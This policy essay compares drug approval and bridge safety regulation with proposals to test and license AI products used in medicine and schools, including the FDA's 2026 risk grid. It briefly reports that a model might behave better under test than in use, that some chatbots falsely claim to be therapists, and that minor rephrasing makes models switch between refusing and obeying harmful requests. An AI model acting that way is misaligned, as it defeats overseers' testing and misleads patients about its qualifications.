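# Testing and licensing AI for medicine and education: what bridge and drug regulation can lend

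## How bridges and drugs came to need approval, and why AI is compared with them

A company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States. On Britain's trunk roads, engineers from outside the design team must check the design of a major bridge, and a highway authority must approve it, before a contractor builds it. General-purpose language models, the AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reached patients and pupils largely without any such review. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some of the AI companies have argued over whether AI should need approval too, and many of them cite drug approval as the precedent.

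A general-purpose language model is an AI model trained on very large amounts of text that people can put to many uses its maker did not specify. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the broader term "foundation model", which also covers models for images and sound, and gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example. A deployed product is the tool that a patient, doctor, pupil or teacher opens, and it combines a model with instructions, filters, data sources and an interface. ChatGPT, which OpenAI built on such models, is one such product. Companies have also built foundation models into the search engine Bing, the language-learning tool Duolingo Max and a video game called AI Dungeon, a range that suggests how hard it is to tell from the model alone what people will do with it.

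Patients describe symptoms to AI products or ask what a test result means, and clinicians use them to draft notes and letters and to look things up. Pupils ask for explanations, practice questions and, often, finished essays, while teachers ask for lesson plans and help with marking. Some of them use products sold for the purpose, but much of this happens in general chatbots, where the same system answers questions about a rash and about the French Revolution. Drug and device regulators start from a product's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting its maker has in mind, and a general chatbot has no single intended use.

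### Drugs: 1937 and 1962

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide for some time, as a tablet or powder, to treat streptococcal infections. In June 1937, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, and Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". Nobody tested it for toxicity, which the law did not require. The elixir killed 107 people, many of them children, according to FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, though other counts differ by a few.

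The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the bottles. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made and distributed, and those six gallons caused the deaths. The agency had legal grounds to seize the rest because the word "elixir" on the label implied an alcoholic solution, and the product contained no alcohol. Ballentine notes that if the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to ensure its recovery.

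A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stalled in Congress since 1933. In 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required makers to show that a new drug was safe before marketing it. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, a medical history of the episode, describes how the FDA went from mostly confiscating adulterated drugs to increasingly overseeing the evaluation of new ones. But the Act left a large loophole, because a maker could sell a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

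Thalidomide exposed a weakness in American drug regulation. The William S. Merrill Company applied to sell the sedative in the United States under the name Kevadon, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the safety evidence was thin and more anecdotal than clinical. Elsewhere, thousands of children whose mothers had taken the drug were born with missing or shortened limbs. In the United States, the company had already given the drug to 1,200 physicians without the agency's knowledge, and 17 such births followed, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

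Under the amendments that President Kennedy signed in October 1962, no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it, which closed the 60-day loophole. The amendments also required makers to prove that a drug was effective through "adequate and well-controlled" clinical studies, which in practice came to mean trials in stages. Thalidomide's problem had been safety, not effectiveness. Senator Estes Kefauver had opened hearings in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much and advertisements were misleading them, and the thalidomide disaster seems to have won his reform the votes it needed. The effectiveness requirement also applied to drugs already approved. In 1966 the FDA commissioned a review of some 4,000 drugs that it had allowed on evidence of safety alone, and in 1970 a federal appeals court held that commercial success by itself was not substantial evidence that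 a drug was safe and effective.

### Bridges: 1967 and 1970

The United States had no federal bridge safety programme until the Silver Bridge fell into the Ohio River at rush hour on 15 December 1967, killing 46 people. *Happy 50th Anniversary*, Hartmann and Weingroff's history for the Federal Highway Administration, traces the collapse to a defect a tenth of an inch deep in one eyebar, a steel link in the chain that held up the deck. The National Transportation Safety Board found that corrosion and stress had enlarged the flaw over the bridge's 40-year life. Once the bar broke, the main spans and towers came down in about a minute.

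Congress ordered national bridge inspection standards in 1968, and they took effect in 1971. Trained inspectors had to examine bridges at regular intervals and report in writing. Officials used the reports to decide which bridges needed load limits, repair or closure. The rules at first covered only bridges on federally aided highways, but in 1979 the government extended them to bridges on all public roads.

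Such inspections probably would not have saved the Silver Bridge. NTSB (1970) concluded that no method then known could have found the flaw without taking the joint apart. When engineers designed the bridge in 1927, they did not know that this kind of corrosion could attack this kind of steel in rural air. Inspections do catch more ordinary decay, which was common. A 1971 federal report classed 88,900 of the country's 563,500 highway bridges as critically deficient.

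Britain's checks came out of failures during construction. In the 1960s many designers took up the steel box girder, a hollow beam made of thin stiffened plates. On 2 June 1970 a half-built span of the Cleddau Bridge at Milford Haven in Wales buckled and fell, killing four people. The consulting firm Freeman, Fox & Partners, which was responsible for both this bridge and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne, called the Welsh collapse a once-in-a-lifetime occurrence but still strengthened the Melbourne bridge. On 15 October a span there fell 50 metres and killed 35 people. Workers had been removing bolts to flatten a buckle in the steel, and had taken out 37 when the rest gave way. Engineers Ireland's *West Gate Bridge collapse* puts much of the blame for the run of box-girder failures on a general ignorance of how thin plates behave, which extended to the design codes, so a designer could follow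 the code and still get the design wrong.

Within three weeks the British government had announced an independent technical committee, which sat under the scientist Sir Alec Merrison. Its interim rules had immediate effects. In July 1971, as Hansard (1971) records, the environment secretary, Peter Walker, answered questions about his decision to close 42 bridges in part and delay the construction of 61 others, although he considered the risk to bridges in service slight. Firth, in *Learning from history*, lists the committee's main procedural recommendations:

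- a review of the finished bridge's design by engineers who had no part in it
- a similar outside review of how the contractor meant to put the bridge up, including any temporary structures
- a clear division of responsibility between engineer and contractor
- enough qualified supervisors on site, from both.

British engineers still work under a descendant of that system. The Highways Agency's *Technical Approval of Highway Structures* (2002), since replaced by newer versions, describes the procedure. The designer proposes criteria for the structure, and a Technical Approval Authority has to agree to them. A checker then examines the design, and both the designer and the checker certify that it complies. Structures fall into four categories according to their complexity and what would happen if they failed, so a roadside mast gets less scrutiny than a long bridge.

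### The parts the two regimes share

Seven elements of regulation appear in the histories of both bridges and drugs. In the table, the drug column describes American practice, and the bridge column combines British approval before construction with American inspection afterwards.

| Working part | Medicines | Bridges |
|---|---|---|
| A defined product | A particular drug, registered with the FDA before human trials | One structure at one site, built to agreed criteria |
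| Proof before use | Clinical studies of safety and effectiveness | Calculations showing that the design meets the criteria, with a margin |
| An independent check | FDA staff review evidence that the company produced | A checker examines the designer's work |
| Licensed or qualified people | Many drugs require a licensed practitioner's prescription | Senior engineers sign certificates; inspectors must meet training rules |
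| Monitoring | Reports of side effects, factory inspections, further trials | Periodic inspection with written reports |
| Control of changes | The FDA considers revisions to labels and warnings | A change to the agreed criteria needs fresh approval |
| Power to refuse or withdraw | The FDA can reject a drug or take it off the market | The authority can reject a proposal; officials can limit loads or close a bridge |

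Bridge and drug regulation differ most in what a single decision covers. Engineers approve each bridge individually, for a known site and known loads, without first building and testing hundreds of copies. The FDA approves one drug for millions of people, so it can demand trials on a sample of them, but a mistake can harm people wherever the drug is sold. Massengill's elixir, for example, reached 15 states within weeks.

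A language model is closer to the drug in this respect, because every user of a product may rely on the same model. A hospital or school that sets up its own product on that model is doing something more like building a bridge on a particular site. The box girder bridges are a warning that separate projects can share a weakness. Many depended on the same imperfect understanding of thin steel, and two collapses put dozens of others in doubt.

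### How the comparison reached AI

On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about AI: Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry. Senator John Kennedy asked each of them which rules they would make. Marcus first proposed a safety review like the FDA's before any wide release. If a company wants to introduce something to a hundred million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it" (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). He also asked for an agency that could monitor AI after release and recall it, and for safety research funding.

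Marcus (2023) gave details of the proposal the following month in his written answers, *Replies to Senate Queries*. A company planning a large release would submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Outside experts would evaluate it and could demand more data. Small research releases would need little more than registration. Marcus compared the process to clinical trials but said he was not an expert in how to structure an agency.

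Of the other witnesses, Altman proposed an agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities", tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. He said the licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems. Montgomery instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI, stricter where the risk was higher. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted this could work, because the same tool that writes a joke can help with election fraud.

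OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, but Altman also argued that companies should release AI systems to the public while the systems are still weak, so that people can find their limits and learn what rules are needed. Drug law since 1938 has taken the opposite view, at least where the public would be the test subjects. Altman's position seems reasonable enough for a chatbot that writes limericks, but it is harder to accept for one that advises on a child's fever.

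"License" carried more than one meaning that day. Marcus used it for a decision about a product and Altman for permission to run a project, and much of the later debate has the same looseness. The terms are worth separating:

- Approval is a regulator's decision, on evidence, that a product may go into use. Pre-market approval is a rule that nobody may sell the product until the regulator has accepted that evidence.
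- Certification is an assessor's written statement that a product meets a published standard.
- An audit is an examination of a product or an organisation against stated criteria, using its records, systems or behaviour.
- Accreditation is official recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial enough to certify others.
- A licence is legal permission to practise or operate, which the issuing authority can limit, suspend or withdraw.

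A product can therefore stay on sale even after a damning audit. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) centre their analysis on this point. Approval regulation, as they call it, combines compulsory testing with a regulator's veto, and each strengthens the other. Firms test more, and in the way the regulator wants, because the regulator can refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell also argue that in many fields, including medicine, approval operates alongside other kinds of control. Some libertarian opponents of an FDA for AI would rely on lawsuits and self-regulation, but the case for these does not by itself defeat the case for approval, on Carpenter and Ezell's account.

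They are still sceptical of simply applying drug approval to AI. They argue that drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, can see that testing has taken place, and mostly knows which harms to look for, such as liver damage. They doubt that the most advanced AI models meet those conditions. But they are writing about general models and the very broad risks that come with them. A tutor for twelve-year-olds or a tool that summarises hospital notes is narrower, and its users can be identified and its errors counted. The comparison with drugs and bridges raises the question of whether approval could work for products like these when the underlying model has no fixed purpose and its maker can change it at any time.

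## What is being approved: a model, a product or a use

The FDA approves a drug for a specific use, and the label states the condition, the dose and the group of patients. It kept thalidomide off the market as a sedative in the 1960s, but in 1998 it approved the same molecule for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Bridges are similarly approved for stated loads, and the engineers' calculations don't cover a lorry above the posted weight limit.

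A general-purpose language model has no such label. Before a regulator can ask whether it is safe enough, someone has to decide whether an approval would cover the underlying model, the deployed product, or the product in one stated use.

### Why a test needs a defined object

A hospital can measure how often an AI tool leaves drug allergies out of discharge summaries by dividing the number of summaries with such an omission by the number written for patients with drug allergies. Nobody can measure how often the model is wrong in general, because that depends on what people ask it and what counts as wrong. A simplified account of an allergy might be suitable for a biology lesson but dangerous in a hospital record.

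Whatever is being tested also has to stay the same while results are collected. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients with a drug or a hip implant because both the product and the experience are comparable across patients. If half the hospitals using an AI tool rewrite its instructions or connect it to different records, the hospitals' error counts no longer describe one product.

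American device law already depends on a product's stated purpose. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI. Most came through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The comparison includes intended use, so a maker cannot show equivalence for a product that has no intended use.

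Reviewing only the model would take the least work, since one decision could cover every product that uses it. But a good result for the model may not hold for the product. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm that advises health technology companies, lists some of what a product adds to the model: the prompts, the documents it looks up, the filters, the workflow and the interface. Reviewing the whole product covers these additions but doesn't settle what the product is for, and a tool that drafts referral letters well may choose doses badly. Reviewing the product for a stated use gives reviewers a basis for setting the pass mark, but it requires more reviews. A model inside 200 products with five uses each would need a thousand decisions instead of one.

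### Where approval fits the model badly

Carpenter and Ezell's first doubt about an FDA for the most advanced models is that the product is hard to define. Drug regulators can register a molecule, but a model keeps changing after its developer releases it. Other companies train it further or wrap it in software that lets it use tools, and either step can change how risky it is. A regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product, and whether a second model with much the same design and training data counts as new. Officials in the United States and the European Union have tried to define which models deserve attention, and critics have called the definitions too wide in some respects and too narrow in others.

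It is also unclear whom to regulate. The company that deploys a model often makes the choices that matter most for safety, so a regulator might want to approve those choices. But that company may lack the developer's expertise, money and inside knowledge of the model.

Carpenter and Ezell worry more about harms that nobody can list. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described uncertainty in which people can name the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell argue that with advanced AI, people may not even be able to name the events. They compare AI testing with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. People tend to test for what they have already imagined. A model might also behave better under test than in use.

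AI's risks could also spread more easily than a drug's. A failed drug mostly sits on a shelf, but someone can steal or copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model anywhere. Developers can also move to countries with looser rules. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some models would need approval before a large training run, well before any sale, and they think international coordination matters far more for AI than for medicines.

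Carpenter and Ezell do not call approval impossible. Training the largest models takes so much computing power that a regulator might detect it, and the cost may keep the number of firms manageable. Officials could use lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, to learn which harms occur and how to measure them while researchers improve the tests. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. Europe's drug rules were once weaker than America's, but they moved towards the American standard rather than dragging it down. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that under this gradual approach the worst harms might occur before regulators have learned these lessons.

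The boundary problem is smaller in a clinic or a classroom, but it remains. A hospital knows which product it bought and can ask for a version number, but the supplier may replace the model it runs on. The harms are also easier to list, but open conversation brings back some of the uncertainty, because a pupil who asks about fractions may be talking about self-harm an hour later.

The argument about spreading risk is weakest here, because a wrong dose does not pass from one patient to the next. But a hundred hospitals can rely on the same model and make the same mistake in the same week, which is closer to the box girder problem than to contagion.

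Medicine also has the surrounding institutions that Carpenter and Ezell find missing for advanced AI. Drug approval works partly because licensed professionals prescribe, insurers decide what to pay for, and courts hear injury claims. A medical AI product could fit into that arrangement. Schools have qualified teachers but no obvious counterpart to the insurer that refuses to pay for an unproven treatment.

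### Regulating the application

The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, was more hopeful about narrow products in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). The institute takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI agency, and it calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor. It argues that the FDA's methods translate best to the application, meaning the finished product in its eventual use, because safety and effectiveness are most feasible to check at that stage. Testing the base model may be an intractable problem, it says, because testers would have to identify in advance the whole range of harms the model might cause. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks across a whole system, may be a better guide for base models.

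The stronger argument for approving specific uses is about benefit. The institute argues that AI policy has concentrated on harm, whereas drug regulators weigh harm against evidence that a medicine works. Researchers can measure whether a tutor raises algebra scores, or whether a triage tool shortens the wait for patients who need urgent care, but not whether a language model "works" in general. If approval is to include a test of effectiveness, as American drug law has since 1962, it must therefore be for a specific use.

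AI Now also distinguishes the organisation that buys an AI system from the people it is used on. An exam board that buys a marking tool may care most about cost and speed, while the pupil, who has no say in the purchase, may care most about a fair grade. A review at the application level can cover both concerns.

Reviewing only finished products has two weaknesses. A reviewer may see the same fault in many products without learning that it comes from the model they share. The institute partly addresses this by asking for compulsory documentation of base models, including their training data. The second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a general chatbot is a finished product with no single use to review.

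The two analyses conflict less than they first appear to, because Carpenter and Ezell mostly describe why approving a model is hard, while AI Now explains why approving a product for a use is easier. For medicine and education, approving a product for a use seems the better place to start, with enough information about the underlying model to trace faults shared by the products built on it.

### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

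The FDA has taken up much the same unit for medical devices in a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content, and they include language models.

The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change in policy and does not address whether existing law would allow its ideas. It contains 26 questions for the public, and RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments. Binding policy may not come soon. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance only years later.

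The FDA would evaluate the finished device that the user sees, set up as it will be in practice, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Developers could volunteer confidential information about a model, but that would not clear the model for any medical use. The FDA also concedes that there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test by ordinary sampling, so it is considering benchmark tests followed by a check in clinical conditions.

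Even under this rule, people can disagree about what the agency has approved. The trade publication MedTech Dive quoted a Health and Human Services spokesperson as saying that no generative AI device had been authorised as of September 2026. Yet Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, counts an UpDoc product cleared in December 2025 as a supervised language-model function in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics also describes the product as a conversation wrapped around a fixed protocol. The disagreement may depend on whether the conversation or the protocol counts as the device.

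### A grid for sorting uses by risk

The FDA proposes to sort functions on a grid with two axes. The horizontal axis records what the software does and how independently. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's client alert, it has four positions:

- information that does not direct anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease
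- information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care
- action under a health professional's supervision
- fully autonomous action.

The vertical axis shows how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The table's examples and their rough levels of potential harm come from the FDA's paper, via Innolitics. The reasons in the last column are general medical background.

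| Function | What the software does | Stakes if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Gives information | Low: the rash usually clears up anyway |
| Say whether chest pain needs a trip to the emergency department | Gives information | High: a missed heart attack can kill |
| Say how to adjust a long-acting insulin dose | Gives information | High: too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar |
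| Prescribe antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Acts | Lower than the stroke example: the diagnosis is settled and treatment is routine |
| Start orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke | Acts | High: the drug can cause bleeding in the brain |

Advice about insulin can be high-risk even though the software never touches the patient, and software that acts is not automatically in the highest-risk category. The risk also depends heavily on small words in the use statement. The strep example is fairly safe because somebody has confirmed the infection. Without the word "confirmed", the software would also be making the diagnosis.

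Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with the international standard for device risk, which is based on the probability and severity of harm. The grid uses independence as a proxy for probability, on the reasoning that errors are more likely to get through when nobody is checking. This is sensible before testing, when the error rate is unknown. It could mislead afterwards, since a reliable tool working alone may do less harm than a poor one supervised by a tired doctor who accepts all its output.

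Classifying a function is harder than the examples suggest because the FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Advice becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without a word like "should". Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make advice less directive. A conversation can also begin with general facts and end in instructions, so the FDA is considering how to assess the course of a realistic conversation.

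The FDA also asks whether the same answer carries more risk when the user is a patient, who is less able than a clinician to spot a mistake. It may place measurements higher on the severity axis when users cannot check them. For tools that decide who needs urgent care, it counts both missed emergencies and false alarms. A tool that sent everyone to hospital would miss no heart attacks, but it would frighten healthy people and fill waiting rooms.

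The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it complains that companies and reviewers lack a consistent basis for placing a device on either axis of the grid, and it asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It also fears that sharp steps between regions of the grid would tempt companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing the risk.

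The Chamber's complaint about criteria is hard to dismiss, even though it has an obvious interest in lighter rules. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. The Chamber is less persuasive when it objects to treating patient-facing tools as riskier by default. It argues that risk depends on how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person is involved, but many patients use these tools on a phone at home with no such person involved.

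### A tutor and an exam marker on the same grid

The FDA does not regulate school software, but its two questions are easy to ask about such software. A homework tutor and an exam marker serve here only as illustrations, since the agency has classified neither.

A tutor that explains photosynthesis gives non-directive information, and one wrong explanation probably does limited harm. If it tells a pupil she is ready to skip a topic, it directs action, and she may not discover a mistake until the exam. Much like a patient, a twelve-year-old also has little ability to check the answer.

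The position of exam-marking software on the grid varies much more with its use. When it suggests marks for a weekly quiz and a teacher approves them, it acts under supervision and the stakes are small. The same software could act autonomously, setting final grades for university entrance with no examiner reading the scripts, and a wrong grade could deprive someone of a place. An appeal process might make an error less severe, but only if pupils can afford to use it and hear back in time. Approval of the software for the quiz should therefore not carry over to the entrance exam.

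The homework tutor also shows a limit of the grid, whose vertical axis measures only the harm from *incorrect* output. If the tutor writes a flawless essay on request, the pupil may learn nothing. Users of medical AI usually need the right answer, but pupils often need to work it out themselves. A regulator that used the grid for schools would need to add the harm from correct answers.

### When nobody claims the use

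All of this applies only to products that count as medical devices. A general chatbot can answer the question about chest pain in much the same words as a specialised triage tool, but if its maker offers it as an all-purpose assistant, the FDA will probably never review it. MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the agency's purview, and Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that she considers them one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. A study in *JMIR Mental Health* found that nearly a quarter of language model users had turned to one for their mental health. At a 2025 meeting of an FDA advisory committee, William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

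Companies therefore have an awkward incentive to keep quiet about health, because building a triage tool, testing it and advertising its purpose invites regulation, and a company that doesn't mention health can reach far more patients. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". The discussion paper does not settle which functions are devices, and its insistence on substance over disclaimers applies only to products that already count as devices.

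Nobody licenses medical encyclopaedias or search engines, which is a fair argument for not licensing chatbots that give general facts about diabetes. The argument is weaker when a chatbot takes in someone's age, symptoms and medicines and tells them what to do that night, which is close to what the FDA means by action-directing information. FDA rules already allow the agency to infer intended use from a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as from its label, so it may be able to regulate a general chatbot.

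The gap is wider for homework. The United States has no counterpart to the FDA that must approve educational software before pupils use it. A school can choose an AI tutor and block others on its network, but pupils can still use those on their phones at home. The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, but this classification, too, depends on the purpose the provider intends.

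Some openly medical products are exempt as well. Since 2016, the American legal definition of a device has excluded certain software that helps health professionals make decisions, known as clinical decision support. In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on this software and on wellness products. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, the agency considers whether the software supports a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and whether the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. The discussion paper leaves that policy unchanged.

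The second condition is hard for a language model to meet. It can give reasons and references on request, but the reasons may not reflect how it produced the answer. A doctor can still check the recommendation against the references, if they are real and there is time. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so software for patients does not qualify.

The wellness exemption covers low-risk products that encourage a healthy lifestyle and do not diagnose or treat disease. The FDA has loosened some of the exemption's limits. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI to its over-the-counter products to give users personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the agency before release. A user with diabetes might treat even a seemingly harmless suggestion, such as taking a walk after lunch, as advice about treatment,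 however the company describes it.

American doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for a condition that is not on its label, and such off-label prescribing is common in cancer care and for children. A general chatbot used for medical advice resembles an off-label drug in that people have found it useful for something its maker never claimed. But an off-label drug has passed trials for some condition, so doctors know a good deal about its doses and side effects. A licensed professional also chooses it for a particular patient and can answer for the choice. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no prescriber and is using a product that no regulator has approved for any purpose. A doctor who consults the same chatbot at work comes closer to the off-label case.

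Regulators could treat a use as intended once the maker knows that many people rely on it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. Under FDA rules since 2021, however, a firm's knowledge that doctors prescribe its approved product off-label does not by itself create a new intended use. A stricter rule for chatbots might push companies to test the health advice their products already give. It might also lead them to block all health questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask.

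## Bridge design: calculated safety margins and load tests

Once a regulator knows what a product is for, somebody has to show that it is safe enough for that use. Bridge engineers do this mostly by calculation, before the bridge is built. In the United States they follow a design code from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which represents the state highway departments. The code uses load and resistance factor design, in which safety margins are derived from a stated probability of failure.

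### From trucks and steel to a design check

The designer starts with limit states, the conditions in which a bridge or one of its parts no longer does its job. The code has four groups of them:

- strength: a part breaks or buckles under the heaviest load expected in the bridge's life
- service: the bridge bends or cracks too much in everyday use
- fatigue and fracture: repeated traffic makes cracks grow
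- extreme events, such as earthquakes and ship collisions.

A bridge has to carry traffic as well as its own weight and its asphalt, which engineers call dead load. The code represents traffic with an imaginary loading that combines a standard truck with an evenly spread weight. Kulicki, Prucz and colleagues (2007), in *Updating the Calibration Report for AASHTO LRFD Code*, explain that the code's researchers could find no reliable American data on truck weights in the 1980s, so they used a survey of 9,250 trucks in Ontario. The researchers calculated the bending and shear that each truck would cause on spans of 10 to 200 feet, treated the results as two weeks of traffic, and extended the curve to 75 years, leaving two extremely heavy trucks out of the projection. They also had almost no data on how often two similar heavy trucks cross side by side, so they assumed that about one truck in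 450 crosses beside a similar one.

Designers calculate a part's nominal strength from its specified material and dimensions. Its real strength differs because the steel may be stronger or weaker than specified, the fabricator may cut it slightly wrong, and the formula is only approximate. Laboratory tests supplied the average and spread for materials. On average, steel girders could resist about 1.12 times the nominal bending load, with a standard deviation of 10% of that average. For reinforced concrete beams, the figures were 1.14 and 13%. The researchers had only summary statistics for the materials, not the raw test results, and they set the allowance for imperfect formulas by engineering judgement.

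The design check then compares loads, scaled up, with strength, usually scaled down:

1.25 × structure's weight + 1.5 × surfacing + 1.75 × traffic ≤ φ × nominal strength

The multipliers on the left are load factors, and φ is the resistance factor, usually 1 or less. Asphalt gets a higher factor than the structure because its thickness varies more, and traffic gets the highest. In a worked example from Puckett and Steelman's *Example Factor Calibration Calculations for Platoon-Permit Loads*, the expected loads bend a beam with a moment of 856 foot-kips, and the load factors raise that to 1,360. The beam therefore has to be about 59% stronger than the expected loads require, before any reduction for φ.

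### The reliability index

Before 1970, according to Caltrans (2024), California's transportation department, designers used only allowable stress design, which keeps the stress in each part below a fixed fraction of what the material can take. The margin is a single safety factor, strength divided by load. A safety factor does not show how much the strength and the load vary, and the reliability index, β, does. When both follow a normal distribution and are independent, the formula is:

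β = (mean resistance − mean load) / √(variance of resistance + variance of load)

The numerator is the average margin. The denominator is the standard deviation of that margin, because the variances of independent quantities add. β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, the point at which the part fails.

Suppose a beam has a mean resistance of 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 100, and faces a mean load of 580 with a standard deviation of 66. The mean margin is 420 and its standard deviation is √(100² + 66²), or about 120, so β is about 3.5. If the margin is normally distributed, the beam has about a 2.3 in 10,000 chance of failing. The safety factor is 1,000 / 580, or 1.72. If both standard deviations doubled, the safety factor would still be 1.72, but β would drop to 1.75 and the chance of failure would rise to about 4%.

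The code's target β for the main strength limit state is the same, 3.5. AASHTO (2010) gives the corresponding probability as 2 in 10,000 over a design life of 75 years, or 2.7 in a million per year.

Strength does not follow a normal distribution closely enough for the simple formula, so Kulicki and colleagues also used simulation. A computer draws random loads and a random strength, checks whether the beam fails, and repeats. Three steel girders each failed 26 to 33 times in 100,000 draws. Across 124 real and hypothetical bridges, each given only the strength that the code requires, β ranged from 2.82 to 4.09, which corresponds to about a hundredfold difference in the probability of failure. The lowest values were for concrete box bridges from the 1970s, and assuming tighter construction tolerances raised them by about 0.3.

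The target also applies to a single member rather than the whole bridge. The bridge magazine Aspire (2008) notes that a failing girder can pass load to its neighbours through the deck, so one failed member need not bring down the bridge. Engineers have plenty of data on failed members but little on whole bridges.

The figure of 2 in 10,000 seems best used to compare designs, not to forecast collapses. The calibration was based on the assumptions that maintenance would preserve the original strength, that legal truck weights would not rise, and that the theory was right. Inspectors therefore have to catch any decay. The designers of the 1960s box girders relied on a theory that was wrong, and calculating β would not have revealed the error.

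### Testing the finished bridge

Before engineers could reliably calculate a bridge's strength, they tested new bridges by loading them, sometimes at the opening ceremony. The Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019) lists bridges in Serbia, Switzerland and France that collapsed during such tests. Load testing became less important as calculation improved in the twentieth century, though France, Italy and Switzerland still require a test before a new bridge opens. Elsewhere, engineers mostly use it for long spans, unusual designs and old bridges whose condition is uncertain.

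In a diagnostic test, engineers apply a known load well below the design load, measure how the bridge bends or stretches, and correct their computer model to match. They also have to discount any stiffness that may not last, such as that from a seized bearing that could later work loose. In a proof test, they apply loads as heavy as those in the code, and the bridge passes if it carries them without permanent damage. Engineers rarely risk this on a bridge that might fail without warning.

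Statistically, a proof test is one success in one trial, which is consistent with almost any failure rate. Engineers can learn much more from it because they can use mechanics to infer what other loads the bridge should carry. For example, a bridge that has carried 40 tonnes without damage should carry 30 tonnes in the same position the next day.

### Why the same calculation is hard for a language model

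Calculating a bridge's safety margin depends on having a physical theory, measured materials, bounded loads, and failures that become more likely as the load grows. These conditions hold much less well for language models.

Engineers can use the equations of mechanics to calculate the stress inside a beam, even under weights that nobody has yet applied. A language model also runs on equations, but engineers have no accepted theory for predicting how it will respond to prompts they have not run. Mathematicians can prove properties of very small neural networks, but *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that exact methods become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

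A laboratory can measure the strength of steel by pulling a sample until it breaks. A developer can read every weight in a model, but the weights don't provide a measure of how well it handles insulin doses. Tests of its behaviour are also noisy. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) describes running the same prompts 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different random settings. A single run matched the majority verdict on whether the model's behaviour was safe only 92.5% of the time. Unlike a beam's strength, a model's behaviour can also change with superficial details. Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading models switched between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after minor changes in phrasing or format.

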